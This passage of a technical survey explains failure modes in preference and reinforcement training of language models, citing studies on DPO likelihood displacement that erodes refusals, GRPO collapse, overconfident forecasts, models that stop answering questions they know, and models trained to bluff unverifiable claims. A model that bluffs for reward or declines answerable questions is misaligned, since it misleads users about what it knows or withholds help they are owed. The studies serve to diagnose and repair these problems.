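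Suppose a harmful prompt has only three possible responses: refusal A, refusal B and a harmful answer. The training pair marks A as better than B, and β is 0.1.

| | Refusal A | Refusal B | Harmful answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.693 |
| One possible result | 80% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 0.626 |
| Another possible result | 26.7% | 2.2% | 71.1% | 0.626 |

Both results raise the ratio of A to B from 3:1 to 12:1, so they have the same loss. But refusals rise to 86.7 per cent in one case and fall to 28.9 per cent in the other.

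Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The displacement is benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, such as the same refusal in other words, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

### No, Never and Yes

To find the simplest case in which this happens, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it, and the model had to answer with a single token. They first gave each model a short round of supervised training on suitable answers, then trained it with DPO for 100 steps.

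Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its largest drop, averaged over runs. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" had one of the three largest increases in all eight runs that the researchers counted. They excluded any run in which the loss ever rose, so unstable optimisation does not explain the result.

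The rise in the probability of "Yes" was temporary. By step 25, nearly all the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front, which mean the same as the preferred answer. A developer who stopped after five steps would often have had a model that agreed with the statement, while one who stopped after 100 would have had a model that disagreed with it, but with slightly unusual capitalization or spacing. Neither developer could have detected the problem from the loss, which fell throughout.

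Other models and settings gave a mixture of the two kinds of displacement. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" took its place. Harm also occurred without the supervised round. When Gemma-2B was trained without it to prefer "No" to "Never", in seven of ten runs "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. A different loss could cause harm too. IPO, a related method that aims for a gap of fixed size instead of an ever wider one, raised the probability of "Yes" in OLMo-1B by an average of 0.50 after 25 steps.

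Earlier researchers blamed displacement on small models, conflicts between many training examples, or the supervised round. These experiments show that it can happen in a model with 8 billion parameters, with a single training example, and with no supervised round, although any of the factors they blamed may still make it worse.

### Pairs of refusals

For the refusal experiment, the researchers took 450 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench dataset, dropped 15 and used 85 per cent of the rest for training. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a second model judged whether each was a refusal. A refusal always ranked above a harmful answer. If both responses were refusals or both were harmful answers, a reward model picked the better one.

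Both chat models already refused most requests, so for over 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. One prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama refused both times in almost the same words, but after training on such pairs, it wrote the email.

Refusals fell by similar amounts on the requests the researchers had held back. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so this was not the loss of safety that developers often accept in exchange for a more helpful model. Picking the winner at random when both responses were of the same kind gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences among refusals did not cause the drop either.

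In some of the pairs, both responses were harmful, so even the preferred one was a poor example of refusing. Razin and colleagues therefore trained the models separately on the pairs of refusals and on the pairs of harmful answers. Refusals dropped in both cases. When they trained on the pairs of refusals, every preferred response was a refusal, so wrong labels cannot explain that drop.

The learning rate may have contributed to the drop in refusals. The researchers used the largest one that still reduced the loss over one pass through the data. In the bandit problem, larger learning rates made lock-in more common, and a smaller one might have preserved more of these models' refusals. However, a developer who tuned the learning rate by the loss alone would have made the same choice.

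### How similar responses shift probability elsewhere

A language model converts the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. Every token z has a list of its own, W_z, and its score is the inner product ⟨W_z, h⟩: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The gap that DPO widens is therefore

log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) = ⟨W₊ − W₋, h⟩

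where W₊ and W₋ belong to the preferred and dispreferred tokens. Training can widen it by changing those two lists, or by moving h in the direction W₊ − W₋. Moving h changes the score of every other token as well, and the tokens that gain most are those whose lists point in that direction.

In the three-response example, training the model to prefer refusal A to refusal B can make the harmful answer more likely. Let each list be a single number that measures how firmly the response refuses: 1 for refusal A, 2 for refusal B and −0.5 for the harmful answer. The preferred refusal, A, is milder, so W₊ − W₋ is −1 and training lowers h. Lowering h by log 4 (about 1.39) divides A's weight by 4, divides B's by 16 and doubles the harmful answer's. The starting weights of 60, 20 and 20 become 15, 1.25 and 40, which rescale to the 26.7, 2.2 and 71.1 per cent in the last row of the table. If each response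 had its own adjustable score instead, training would raise A's score and lower B's by the same amount. Doubling A's weight and halving B's gives the harmless row.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for one prompt and single-token responses. Under training with very small steps, the log-probability of the preferred token changes at the rate

g × [ m − (1 − π₊ + π₋) ⟨W₊, W₋⟩ − Σ π(z) ⟨W_z, W₊ − W₋⟩ ]

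Here g is positive, m is never negative, π₊ and π₋ are the two tokens' current probabilities, and the sum runs over all the other tokens. The preferred token loses probability when m is outweighed by the terms after it. One of those terms is large when the preferred and dispreferred tokens have similar lists, and the other is large when other likely tokens have lists that point along the difference between those two lists.

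That difference can have little to do with the preferred token. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part of W₊ − W₋ that lies along "No" has length 0.16, and the perpendicular part has length 3.14. Directions in these lists often correspond to meanings, which helps explain why the probability can go to a word with the opposite meaning.

Longer responses add a dependence on the hidden embeddings at every token. From this the researchers derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

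CHES = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖²

H₊ is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the preferred response, H₋ is the same sum for the dispreferred one, and ‖H₊‖ is the length of H₊. A higher score means the model represents the two responses as more alike. The formula simplifies the theorem by setting all its coefficients to one, although about three in ten of them were not positive in practice.

The CHES score still predicted displacement well. The researchers ranked general-purpose preference pairs by the score, took a group of 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained a model on each group. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only their last hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

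The theory covers the direction of change at each instant, not the whole course of training, and it assumes that training can move each hidden embedding freely. It is also much better at predicting that a long preferred response will lose probability than at predicting which responses will gain it.

### Filtering, a supervised term and distinct pairs

Razin and colleagues tested three remedies on the refusal task. In the first, they kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which left fewer than 20 pairs. They adjusted for length because the plain score tends to be higher when the dispreferred response is longer. In the second, they kept all the pairs and added a supervised term, −λ log π(y⁺), which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response. In the third, they replaced the pairs with more distinct ones, each containing a refusal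 and a harmful answer written by various other models and labelled by people.

| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma | The same, Llama | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| original pairs with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| more distinct pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the supervised term |

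These log-probabilities are for whole responses, so the figures look extreme even where the model's general behaviour changes little. A fall of 48.1, for example, makes a particular response about 10²¹ times less likely.

After filtering, the model refused more often, even though the preferred responses still lost a lot of probability. Much of that probability must have gone to other refusals, so the displacement was mostly benign. A developer who tracked only the preferred responses would have judged the filtered run nearly as bad as the original and chosen the supervised term instead. To catch this failure, developers need to sample new responses and count the refusals.

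The researchers gave the supervised term a fair test by tuning λ to produce the most refusals on the training set. Filtering worked about as well when they kept up to 15 per cent of the pairs as when they kept 5 per cent, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more, so most of the data was unusable. The researchers do not claim that DPO usually does such damage. Developers have used it successfully to make models follow instructions, where many responses are acceptable and displacement may often be benign. Earlier teams had found that DPO often made models worse at mathematics, where few answers are correct.

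### Is the fault in the loss, the data or the update?

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that two policies can improve the same preference objective while redistributing probability in very different ways. The loss therefore doesn't determine which responses become more likely. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses a natural measure of success, which is how often a policy makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other than it was in the reference model. It notes that both responses can lose probability even when their ratio moves the right way. This measure therefore also doesn't show whether the preferred response became more likely overall.

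Pipano and colleagues trace the problem to the derivation of DPO. RLHF penalises the model for moving away from its reference on any response, but the same DPO loss can also be derived from an optimisation problem in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Solving that problem leaves every response in the dataset with at most 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of its reference probability, as long as some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. If the reward were accurate for every response, the lost probability would go to better responses. But a comparison between two refusals contains no information about the reward of a harmful answer, so training on such pairs does nothing to keep that reward low.

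Better data can close this gap without changing the loss. In the three-response example, the data could also include a pair that marks refusal A as better than the harmful answer. If training then makes A 12 times as likely as each of the other two responses, the probabilities must be 85.7, 7.1 and 7.1 per cent, because they add up to 1. This fits the good results from the more distinct pairs.

Whether the preferred response loses probability also depends on which parameters the update can change. Razin and colleagues prove that, with the same loss and the same pair, a preferred single-token response can never lose probability if training changes only the tokens' lists and leaves the prompt's hidden embedding fixed.

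The goal of refusing was correct, and so were the labels on the pairs of refusals. But the DPO loss on those pairs was not a fully correct objective, because a model can minimise it whether it refuses everything or very little. ROME's reward had a similar gap, since it was the same with or without the mining. The loss and the data together allowed the harmful result, and the update then led the model to it. The data is probably the easiest of the three for a developer to fix, because a pair that contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer directly teaches the distinction the developer wants.

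Researchers have also tried changing the loss or the update. Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, which replaces the fixed β with β × π_ref(y)/π(y) for each response. If a preferred response falls to half its reference probability, its β doubles, which strengthens the pressure against a further fall. They report less displacement than DPO and competitive performance, but they trained on summaries of Reddit posts, not refusals. *ACPO* (2026) addresses displacement in models that handle images as well as text by constraining the two responses differently.

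Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that filtering throws away useful comparisons. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. It combines these yes-or-no results into an update, so it can learn from similar pairs without minimising the DPO loss on them. They report better results than existing methods across several families of models, and measurements on individual pairs that are consistent with less displacement. Even this stricter test doesn't fully protect refusals. In the three-response example, A could rise from 60 to 61 per cent and B could fall from 20 to 5, which would raise the harmful answer from 20 per cent to 34.

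### A weaker form in GRPO

Displacement also occurs when a model learns from rewards for its own answers. GRPO, which compares several sampled answers to the same prompt, gives each one the score

A = (r − μ) / s

where r is the answer's reward and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (Dividing by s can also make models overconfident, which is a separate problem.) If two of eight answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer receives the same score, so a solution with nine sound steps and one slip gets a penalty on all ten.

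Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that making wrong answers less likely can also hold back correct answers, which contain many of the same steps. They call this lazy likelihood displacement, "lazy" because the probability of a correct answer may rise only slightly instead of falling. To measure it, they made a single GRPO update on each mathematics question, recorded the change in the correct answers' log-probability, and reset the model before the next question. Some correct answers became less likely, and many became only slightly more likely. The increases were smallest on questions where the answers marked wrong were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format.

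When the researchers removed the penalties on wrong answers, the gains on many of these questions were several times larger. But training a whole model without them lowered its average performance by 1.3 per cent, so the penalties also help. The researchers' fix, NTHR, reduces the penalty only on the tokens in wrong answers that most lower the probability of correct answers. They report consistent improvements on mathematics tests for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

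The problem may be worse where valid answers are rare, as in computer-checked proofs. Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, considers a group with one success and seven failures. The update makes those seven failures less likely, but there are many other ways to fail, and the probability it removes may go to other invalid outputs. Yang calls this mechanism plausible rather than proven, but notes that the developers of Kimina-Prover, a 72-billion-parameter theorem-proving model, saw its output format collapse early in GRPO training and began discarding some of the failed samples at random. Yang's remedy is to train the model first on its own verified outputs, which raised its success rate on a program-verification task from 0.4 to 26.6 per cent before the main reinforcement learning began.

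### The collapse of search agents

In agents that use a search engine, the lazy form can grow until training fails. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions by writing search queries and reading the results. With ordinary GRPO, all four versions collapsed within 300 steps, and their reward dropped to zero.

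The reward was of little use as an early warning. In the run described in detail, the probability of correct responses at first stayed flat while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, the probability declined slowly while the reward kept rising. After step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the updates became much larger, and the reward began to fall.

By step 140, about 60 per cent of the wrong responses began with a good search query, one that found the same documents as a correct response did. GRPO penalised those queries along with the wrong answers that followed, which made the same queries less likely in correct responses too. Search results make the problem worse because they are unlike the model's own writing, and the model gives lower probabilities to what it writes after reading them. Low-probability wrong responses produce stronger negative updates, which lower the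 probability of correct responses further, in a repeating cycle that Deng and colleagues call a death spiral. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update made the correct responses less likely on more than half of the sampled questions.

Their repair, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update makes a good response less likely. It covers responses that scored at least the group average, and checks each action, such as one search query, separately. If the action's total log-probability has fallen, the penalty is

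Σ max(0, log π_old(token) − log π_new(token))

summed over the tokens in the action, so only the tokens that lost probability count. With a weight of 0.01 on this penalty, the collapse came at about step 220 instead of 200. With a weight of 0.2, it did not happen.

| Model | GRPO, average score | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
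| Qwen2.5-7B base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |

The scores are averages over seven sets of questions. The 3B base model tended to search only once, and its score rose to 44.0 per cent with a variant that penalises falls on the final answer less than falls on the searching and reasoning. The GRPO figures come from an earlier team's best checkpoints before collapse, which favours GRPO. That team also allowed four rounds of searching instead of three, so the comparison is not exact.

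Other researchers have blamed the collapse on small mismatches between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. The success of LLDS is good evidence that falling probabilities are part of the cause, because its penalty specifically targets those falls. It is weaker evidence that the falls start the collapse, since a penalty that restrains harmful updates could also stop a collapse that began another way. PPO, an older method that estimates the value of each state instead of comparing answers within a group, stays comparatively stable on the same task.

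## Reasoning models that become overconfident or stop answering

GRPO can also make a model overconfident. When the model has to predict outcomes that depend partly on chance, a single division in GRPO's update rule can push nearly all its forecasts close to 0 or 100 per cent, even though calibrated forecasts would earn a higher reward.

### The group average and the division

As in the previous section, GRPO samples a group of G answers to each prompt. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by s, the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

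The group mean is a baseline. PPO gets its baseline by training a second model to predict the reward, which takes extra computing power. RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, uses the mean reward of the other answers in the group. Neither PPO nor RLOO divides by the group's standard deviation.

GRPO's mean includes the answer's own reward, which on average multiplies the scores by (G − 1)/G. This slows learning slightly but does not change its direction. Dividing by s matters more because s varies from group to group. In a group of eight with rewards of 1 and 0, a single correct answer scores +2.65, but if four answers are correct, each scores only +1. Dividing by s therefore gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all the rewards are the same.

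For a mathematics problem with a fixed answer, this changes the emphasis of training but not its goal. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO then maximises an increasing function of the chance of a correct answer, so a model that always answers correctly is still the best possible one.

### A reward for honest forecasts

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied what happens when the same question can have different outcomes. Their models state a probability x that an event will happen. The reward is log x if it happens and log(1 − x) if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the expected reward is

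q log x + (1 − q) log(1 − x)

The slope of the expected reward, q/x − (1 − q)/(1 − x), is zero only at x = q, so an honest forecast gets the highest reward on average. Statisticians call a reward with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, a forecast of 70 per cent gets an average reward of −0.61. A forecast of 99 per cent gets −1.39, much worse than the −0.69 for a forecast of 50 per cent, which expresses complete ignorance.

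The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. The researchers drew each category's chance of a "yes" at random between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they used a simple table that chose one of 99 forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. GRPO pushed the forecast to 0.01 for every category with a true chance below one half and to 0.99 for every category with a true chance above it.

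In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, predicted the results of real laboratory work. Biologists had used the gene-editing technology CRISPR to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time. The model had to estimate the chance that reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. Bereket and Leskovec balanced the data so that half the effects were strong, and tested the model on genes they had left out of training.

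To measure calibration, the forecasts were sorted into ten bins. The calibration error is the average gap between a bin's average forecast and the share of its events that happened.

| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Accuracy | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
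| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

The figure of 0.239 is what total overconfidence would produce, because categories with a true chance above one half average about 0.75, and forecasting 0.99 for all of them leaves a gap of 0.24. This overconfidence doesn't lower accuracy, which depends only on which side of one half a forecast falls. But the forecasts did become worse at ranking events by likelihood. On the artificial data, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" was 0.75 with GRPO and 0.82 with the other methods. On the gene data, it was 0.69 with GRPO and 0.72 with the others.

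On the gene data, the reward on held-out questions began to fall early in GRPO training. Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where the forecasts would end up. A developer who stopped training when the held-out reward peaked would have had a less overconfident model.

Removing the division fixed the calibration, which is strong evidence that the division caused the problem. GRPO and PPO also share a step called clipping, which limits how far an update can move a probability, but changing the limit on the artificial data made almost no difference. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that clipping makes a model's outputs more deterministic when rewards are random, although a random reward is not a correct objective.

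### Why the higher forecast wins

A group of two forecasts is enough to show the bias. Suppose the true chance of an event is q, and the two forecasts are p + d and p − d, where d is small and positive.

If the event happens, the higher forecast earns more. For small d, it ends up about d/p above the group mean, and the lower forecast is the same distance below. If the event doesn't happen, the lower forecast earns more, and each is about d/(1 − p) from the mean. Without the division, the higher forecast's average score is therefore

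q × d/p − (1 − q) × d/(1 − p) = d (q − p) / [p(1 − p)]

This is positive when p is below q, negative when p is above q, and zero when they are equal, so training moves the forecast p towards the true probability q and stops when the two match.

The standard deviation of two numbers is their distance from their mean. Dividing by it turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1, however large or small. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) likewise notes that in a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The higher forecast's average score becomes

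q × 1 − (1 − q) × 1 = 2q − 1

which no longer depends on p. If q is above one half, the higher forecast gains at every p, even when both forecasts are already far too high. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, the exact figures are:

| The two forecasts | Higher forecast's average score, no division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.55 | +0.040 | +0.4 |
| 0.65 and 0.75 | 0.000 | +0.4 |
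| 0.85 and 0.95 | −0.126 | +0.4 |

In the last row, the higher forecast does slightly better 70 per cent of the time and much worse 30 per cent of the time. The large losses should outweigh the small gains, but the division makes each loss the same size as each gain.

Bereket and Leskovec explain the bias with an approximate formula for larger groups. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, a forecast's average score is

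q (r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − q)(r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀

Here r₁ is the forecast's reward if the event happens, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and typical standard deviation of the group's rewards in that case. r₀, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities if the event doesn't happen. With two forecasts, each reward's difference from the mean is equal in size to the σ it is divided by, so the formula gives the higher forecast q − (1 − q), the same 2q − 1.

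In this formula, the bias depends on how the forecasts are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and the division causes no bias. If they cluster above one half, the rewards vary more when the event fails to happen, so σ₀ is larger and the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. The smaller penalty pushes the forecasts higher, which shrinks the penalty further.

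Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *AlphaBet* that in very large groups, dividing by σ changes the target of training. The update pushes towards a distorted probability for each outcome, proportional to that outcome's true probability divided by its σ. If the true chance is 0.7 and the forecasts are tightly clustered around 0.7, the distorted target is about 0.84. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the target rises to 0.93, and then to 0.97. Each round multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the target keeps moving towards certainty.

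They also tested the division on GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model with 106 billion parameters. The model searched news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. They used both the logarithmic reward and the Brier score, another proper rule, which penalises the squared error of a forecast. With either reward, the division made the forecasts too extreme and progressively worse by both measures, although the model picked the right outcome about as often. When there are more than two outcomes, the division can in theory also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

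Overconfidence can also come from the objective. Suppose a model chooses between two options, earning +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If it picks the first option with probability x, and that option is right with probability q, the expected reward is (2q − 1)(2x − 1). Whenever q is above one half, the model maximises this by picking the first option with certainty (x = 1). The push towards a higher x is again proportional to 2q − 1. In the two-forecast case, GRPO's division therefore turns a reward for honest probabilities into a reward for backing the likelier outcome.

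*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) measured the size of this effect on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Models trained by GRPO were at least 99 per cent confident in 60.6 to 68.5 per cent of their wrong answers. For models trained on a Brier score, the share was 0.3 to 1.2 per cent. Removing the division would not repair a model whose reward itself favours certainty.

Developers may still want the division for some tasks. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that the division made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free, but that removing it improved both the quality and variety of answers when rewards came from a noisy reward model.

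### Paying nothing for "I don't know"

A model can avoid overconfident errors by declining to answer. One popular reward pays +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model's answer is right with probability q, answering earns on average

m = q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

The expected reward for answering is positive only when q, the model's chance of being right, is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4.5, the model should answer only if q is above 82 per cent. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed that training on this reward can instead produce a model that answers nothing. They also judge the finished model by this score, so the training objective matches what they want.

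In one of their simulations, a model gets 90 per cent of the easy half of its questions right and 20 per cent of the hard half. With λ = 4.5, the average reward for answering is +0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one. The best policy answers only the easy questions and averages 0.225 per question across the whole set. A model that answers everything averages −1.475.

Suppose the model answers a question with probability σ = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), so that a higher v makes it answer more often. If every question had its own v, training would raise v on the easy questions and lower it on the hard ones. But a language model uses many of the same parameters for every question, so lowering v on the hard questions also lowers it on the easy ones. At the start of training, the hard questions push v down more than seven times as strongly as the easy ones push it up, so the model answers fewer questions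 of both kinds.

The average reward rises towards zero as this happens, because a model that never answers loses no points. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the gap shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

### Why the penalty for leaving the starting model fails

One might expect the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, of strength β, to stop the collapse, since that model nearly always answers. On a single question, the combined push on v is

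σ(1 − σ) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the starting value of v. The factor σ(1 − σ) multiplies both the reward's push and the penalty's pull. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. The pull back towards the starting model fades just when the model needs it, and so does the reward's push to answer easy questions.

The penalty is also too small to deter the model from abstaining on every question. For a model that starts by answering 88 per cent of questions, abstaining on everything incurs a penalty of β × log(1/0.12), or about 2.1β. With β = 0.01, that is 0.02 points per question. In the two-kind example, the same model would initially lose about 1.3 points per question by answering. Che and colleagues calculate that at this β the penalty would stop the answer rate from falling only once it reached around one in 10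 trillion.

Reversing the direction of the penalty would help. The usual version averages over the responses of the model in training, so once the model stops answering, the penalty gives little weight to the missing answers. Averaging over the starting model's responses instead makes the penalty grow without limit as answers disappear, which keeps the answer rate roughly proportional to β.

GRPO's division causes another problem when the model rarely answers. If one response in a group of G is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer scores +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. In a group of eight, that is ±2.65, whether λ is 1 or 4.5. The average push is again proportional to 2q − 1, so at λ = 4.5 the threshold for answering falls from 82 to 50 per cent. On questions between those thresholds, GRPO trains the model to answer more, even though those answers have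 a negative expected reward.

### Silence on questions the model can answer

Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models on short factual questions, mixing ones the model usually got right with ones it usually got wrong. The model's first token had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal, so they could calculate its exact probability of answering. They used RLOO, which doesn't use GRPO's division, so that division could not be the cause.

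The researchers followed 500 held-out questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. By step 8,000 the median was at most 0.00002. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept everything else the same, including the random choices. The median stayed at 1.000, which is good evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of training, the collapsed model's reward gradient was zero and its penalty gradient was almost zero, whereas the control's reward gradient was still large.

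The collapse can be temporary. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the answer rate had fallen by step 10 and stayed near 1 in 10,000 for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, and at the end the median probability of answering was 1.0 and the mean was 0.65. Few developers would keep training a model that had answered almost nothing for that long.

Other teams have used similar rewards without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues point out that two of these teams set λ = 1, where GRPO's division does not change the threshold. The teams' training data may also have been easy enough that answering everything did not lose points on average, in which case the collapse should not start. Che and colleagues chose their own training mixture so that the collapse would start. They also did not test refusals in free text, where a model can begin a sentence before it declines.

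### A maze with a safe square

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of collapse without a negative reward. In one task, a small neural network steers through a maze. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, c for retreating to a nearby safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. The goal is always reachable, so a perfect agent would always go there.

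With c = 0.4, both GRPO and RLOO soon produced an agent that went to the safe square every time. In further tests with RLOO, the useful range of c was narrow. At 0.1 the agent almost stopped using the safe square, at 0.2 it sometimes reached the goal but soon stopped improving, and at 0.3 or above it collapsed. Until the agent learns to solve mazes, a guaranteed reward of 0.4 is better than a small chance of 1. Once it always goes to the safe square, it has no successes to learn from.

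RLOO produced the same result in language models. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to abstain on every mathematics problem in its training set. Another, playing Minesweeper, avoided every mine but never finished a board.

Arora and colleagues repaired this by maximising logarithms of probabilities:

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log[1 − P(error)]

The logarithm divides the slope by P, so each success counts for more as success becomes rarer, which offsets the fading gradient. In Minesweeper with c = 0.5, the method won 77.4 per cent of games and hit a mine in 6.0 per cent, compared with 67.4 and 17.0 per cent for a model trained without credit for safe play. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, a cautious setting cut errors from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent of attempts and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

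### Training confidence instead of silence

Che and colleagues propose taking the option to abstain out of training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c that it is right. Developers choose a threshold later, and the finished system withholds any answer whose reported confidence is below it. The training reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is a Brier score, which is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. Since the model always reports a confidence, no answer probability can shrink to zero and take the training signal with it.

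The weight α has to be greater than 1. With α = 0, an honest model scores 1 − q(1 − q) on average. For a hard question with q = 0.3, that is 0.79, but a model that deliberately answered wrong and reported zero confidence would score 1. With any α above 1, a better answer scores higher at every level of confidence.

The researchers tried α = 2 on the same mixture of questions. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions answered after applying the threshold rose from 47 per cent to between 78 and 81 per cent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. The single 7-billion-parameter run reached 98 per cent of questions answered and 94 per cent accuracy. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activations with a simple linear formula, so it is still unknown whether the method works when a model states its confidence in words. Training stated confidence with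 standard GRPO would also risk bringing back the overconfidence that GRPO's division causes.

### Generous rewards, then a cut

The order of training can also determine whether a model learns to bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language. In each puzzle, the model must determine whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. It can answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. A program checks the proof or list.

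The reward was 1 for a valid proof, r for a valid list, 0 for an invalid list, and b for claiming "derivable" without a valid proof. On an underivable puzzle, that claim is a bluff and always earns b. An honest attempt earns r if the list is valid, which happens with probability p, so its average reward is pr. When the payoff ratio pr/b is below 1, bluffing earns more on average, and training makes honest attempts rarer. However, each checked attempt also helps the model learn to write valid lists, which raises p. The model keeps making honest attempts if p rises far enough before they disappear.

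On the harder puzzles, the model began with p = 0.66. Bottman and Oblomkov set r at 1.39 times b, which gave a payoff ratio of 0.92. In three runs that used this setting from the start, the model's rate of honest verdicts on underivable puzzles fell from 94 per cent to between 4 and 15 per cent by step 40. It then recovered slowly, to between 20 and 47 per cent after 160 steps.

The researchers also trained the same model for 200 steps with a larger reward for honesty, given only for valid proofs and lists. This raised p to 0.77. They then reduced the reward to the same r and b as before. The payoff ratio was 0.77 × 1.39, or 1.07, compared with 0.92 using the original p. In three runs, the model stayed at least 67 per cent honest throughout and finished between 78 and 82 per cent.

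The runs that began at the lower setting partly recovered only because the lists were checked. In control runs, honest attempts were rewarded at random, at the model's original success rate, whether or not the list was valid. The expected reward was the same at the start, but the model gained nothing by improving, and the rate of honest attempts ended at 0.2 per cent or less.

The comparison has limits. All three successful runs started from the same pretrained copy, which had trained for 200 more steps than the model it was compared with. The runs that began at the lower setting were still improving when they ended, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have moved the point at which bluffing wins.

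The researchers deliberately rewarded an unchecked answer, so the objective was also flawed. A model that always wrote valid lists would still get more reward by being honest, because r was larger than b. But a model that succeeds 66 per cent of the time would get more by bluffing, and that incentive came from the reward, not the update rule. The researchers rewarded the unchecked answer to imitate software testing, where tests can prove that a program is faulty but not that it is correct. In Datalog they could check both answers, and the runs that rewarded only valid proofs and lists stayed between 90 and 99.5 per cent honest throughout.

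## Predictive policing that keeps sending officers to the same place

Predictive policing systems forecast where crime will happen so that a police force can send officers there. When a force sends officers to one neighbourhood, it does not learn what they would have found in another. If the officers' discoveries then go into the records that train the next forecast, the system learns partly from its own past decisions. This feedback loop can turn a small early difference between two areas into a large one.

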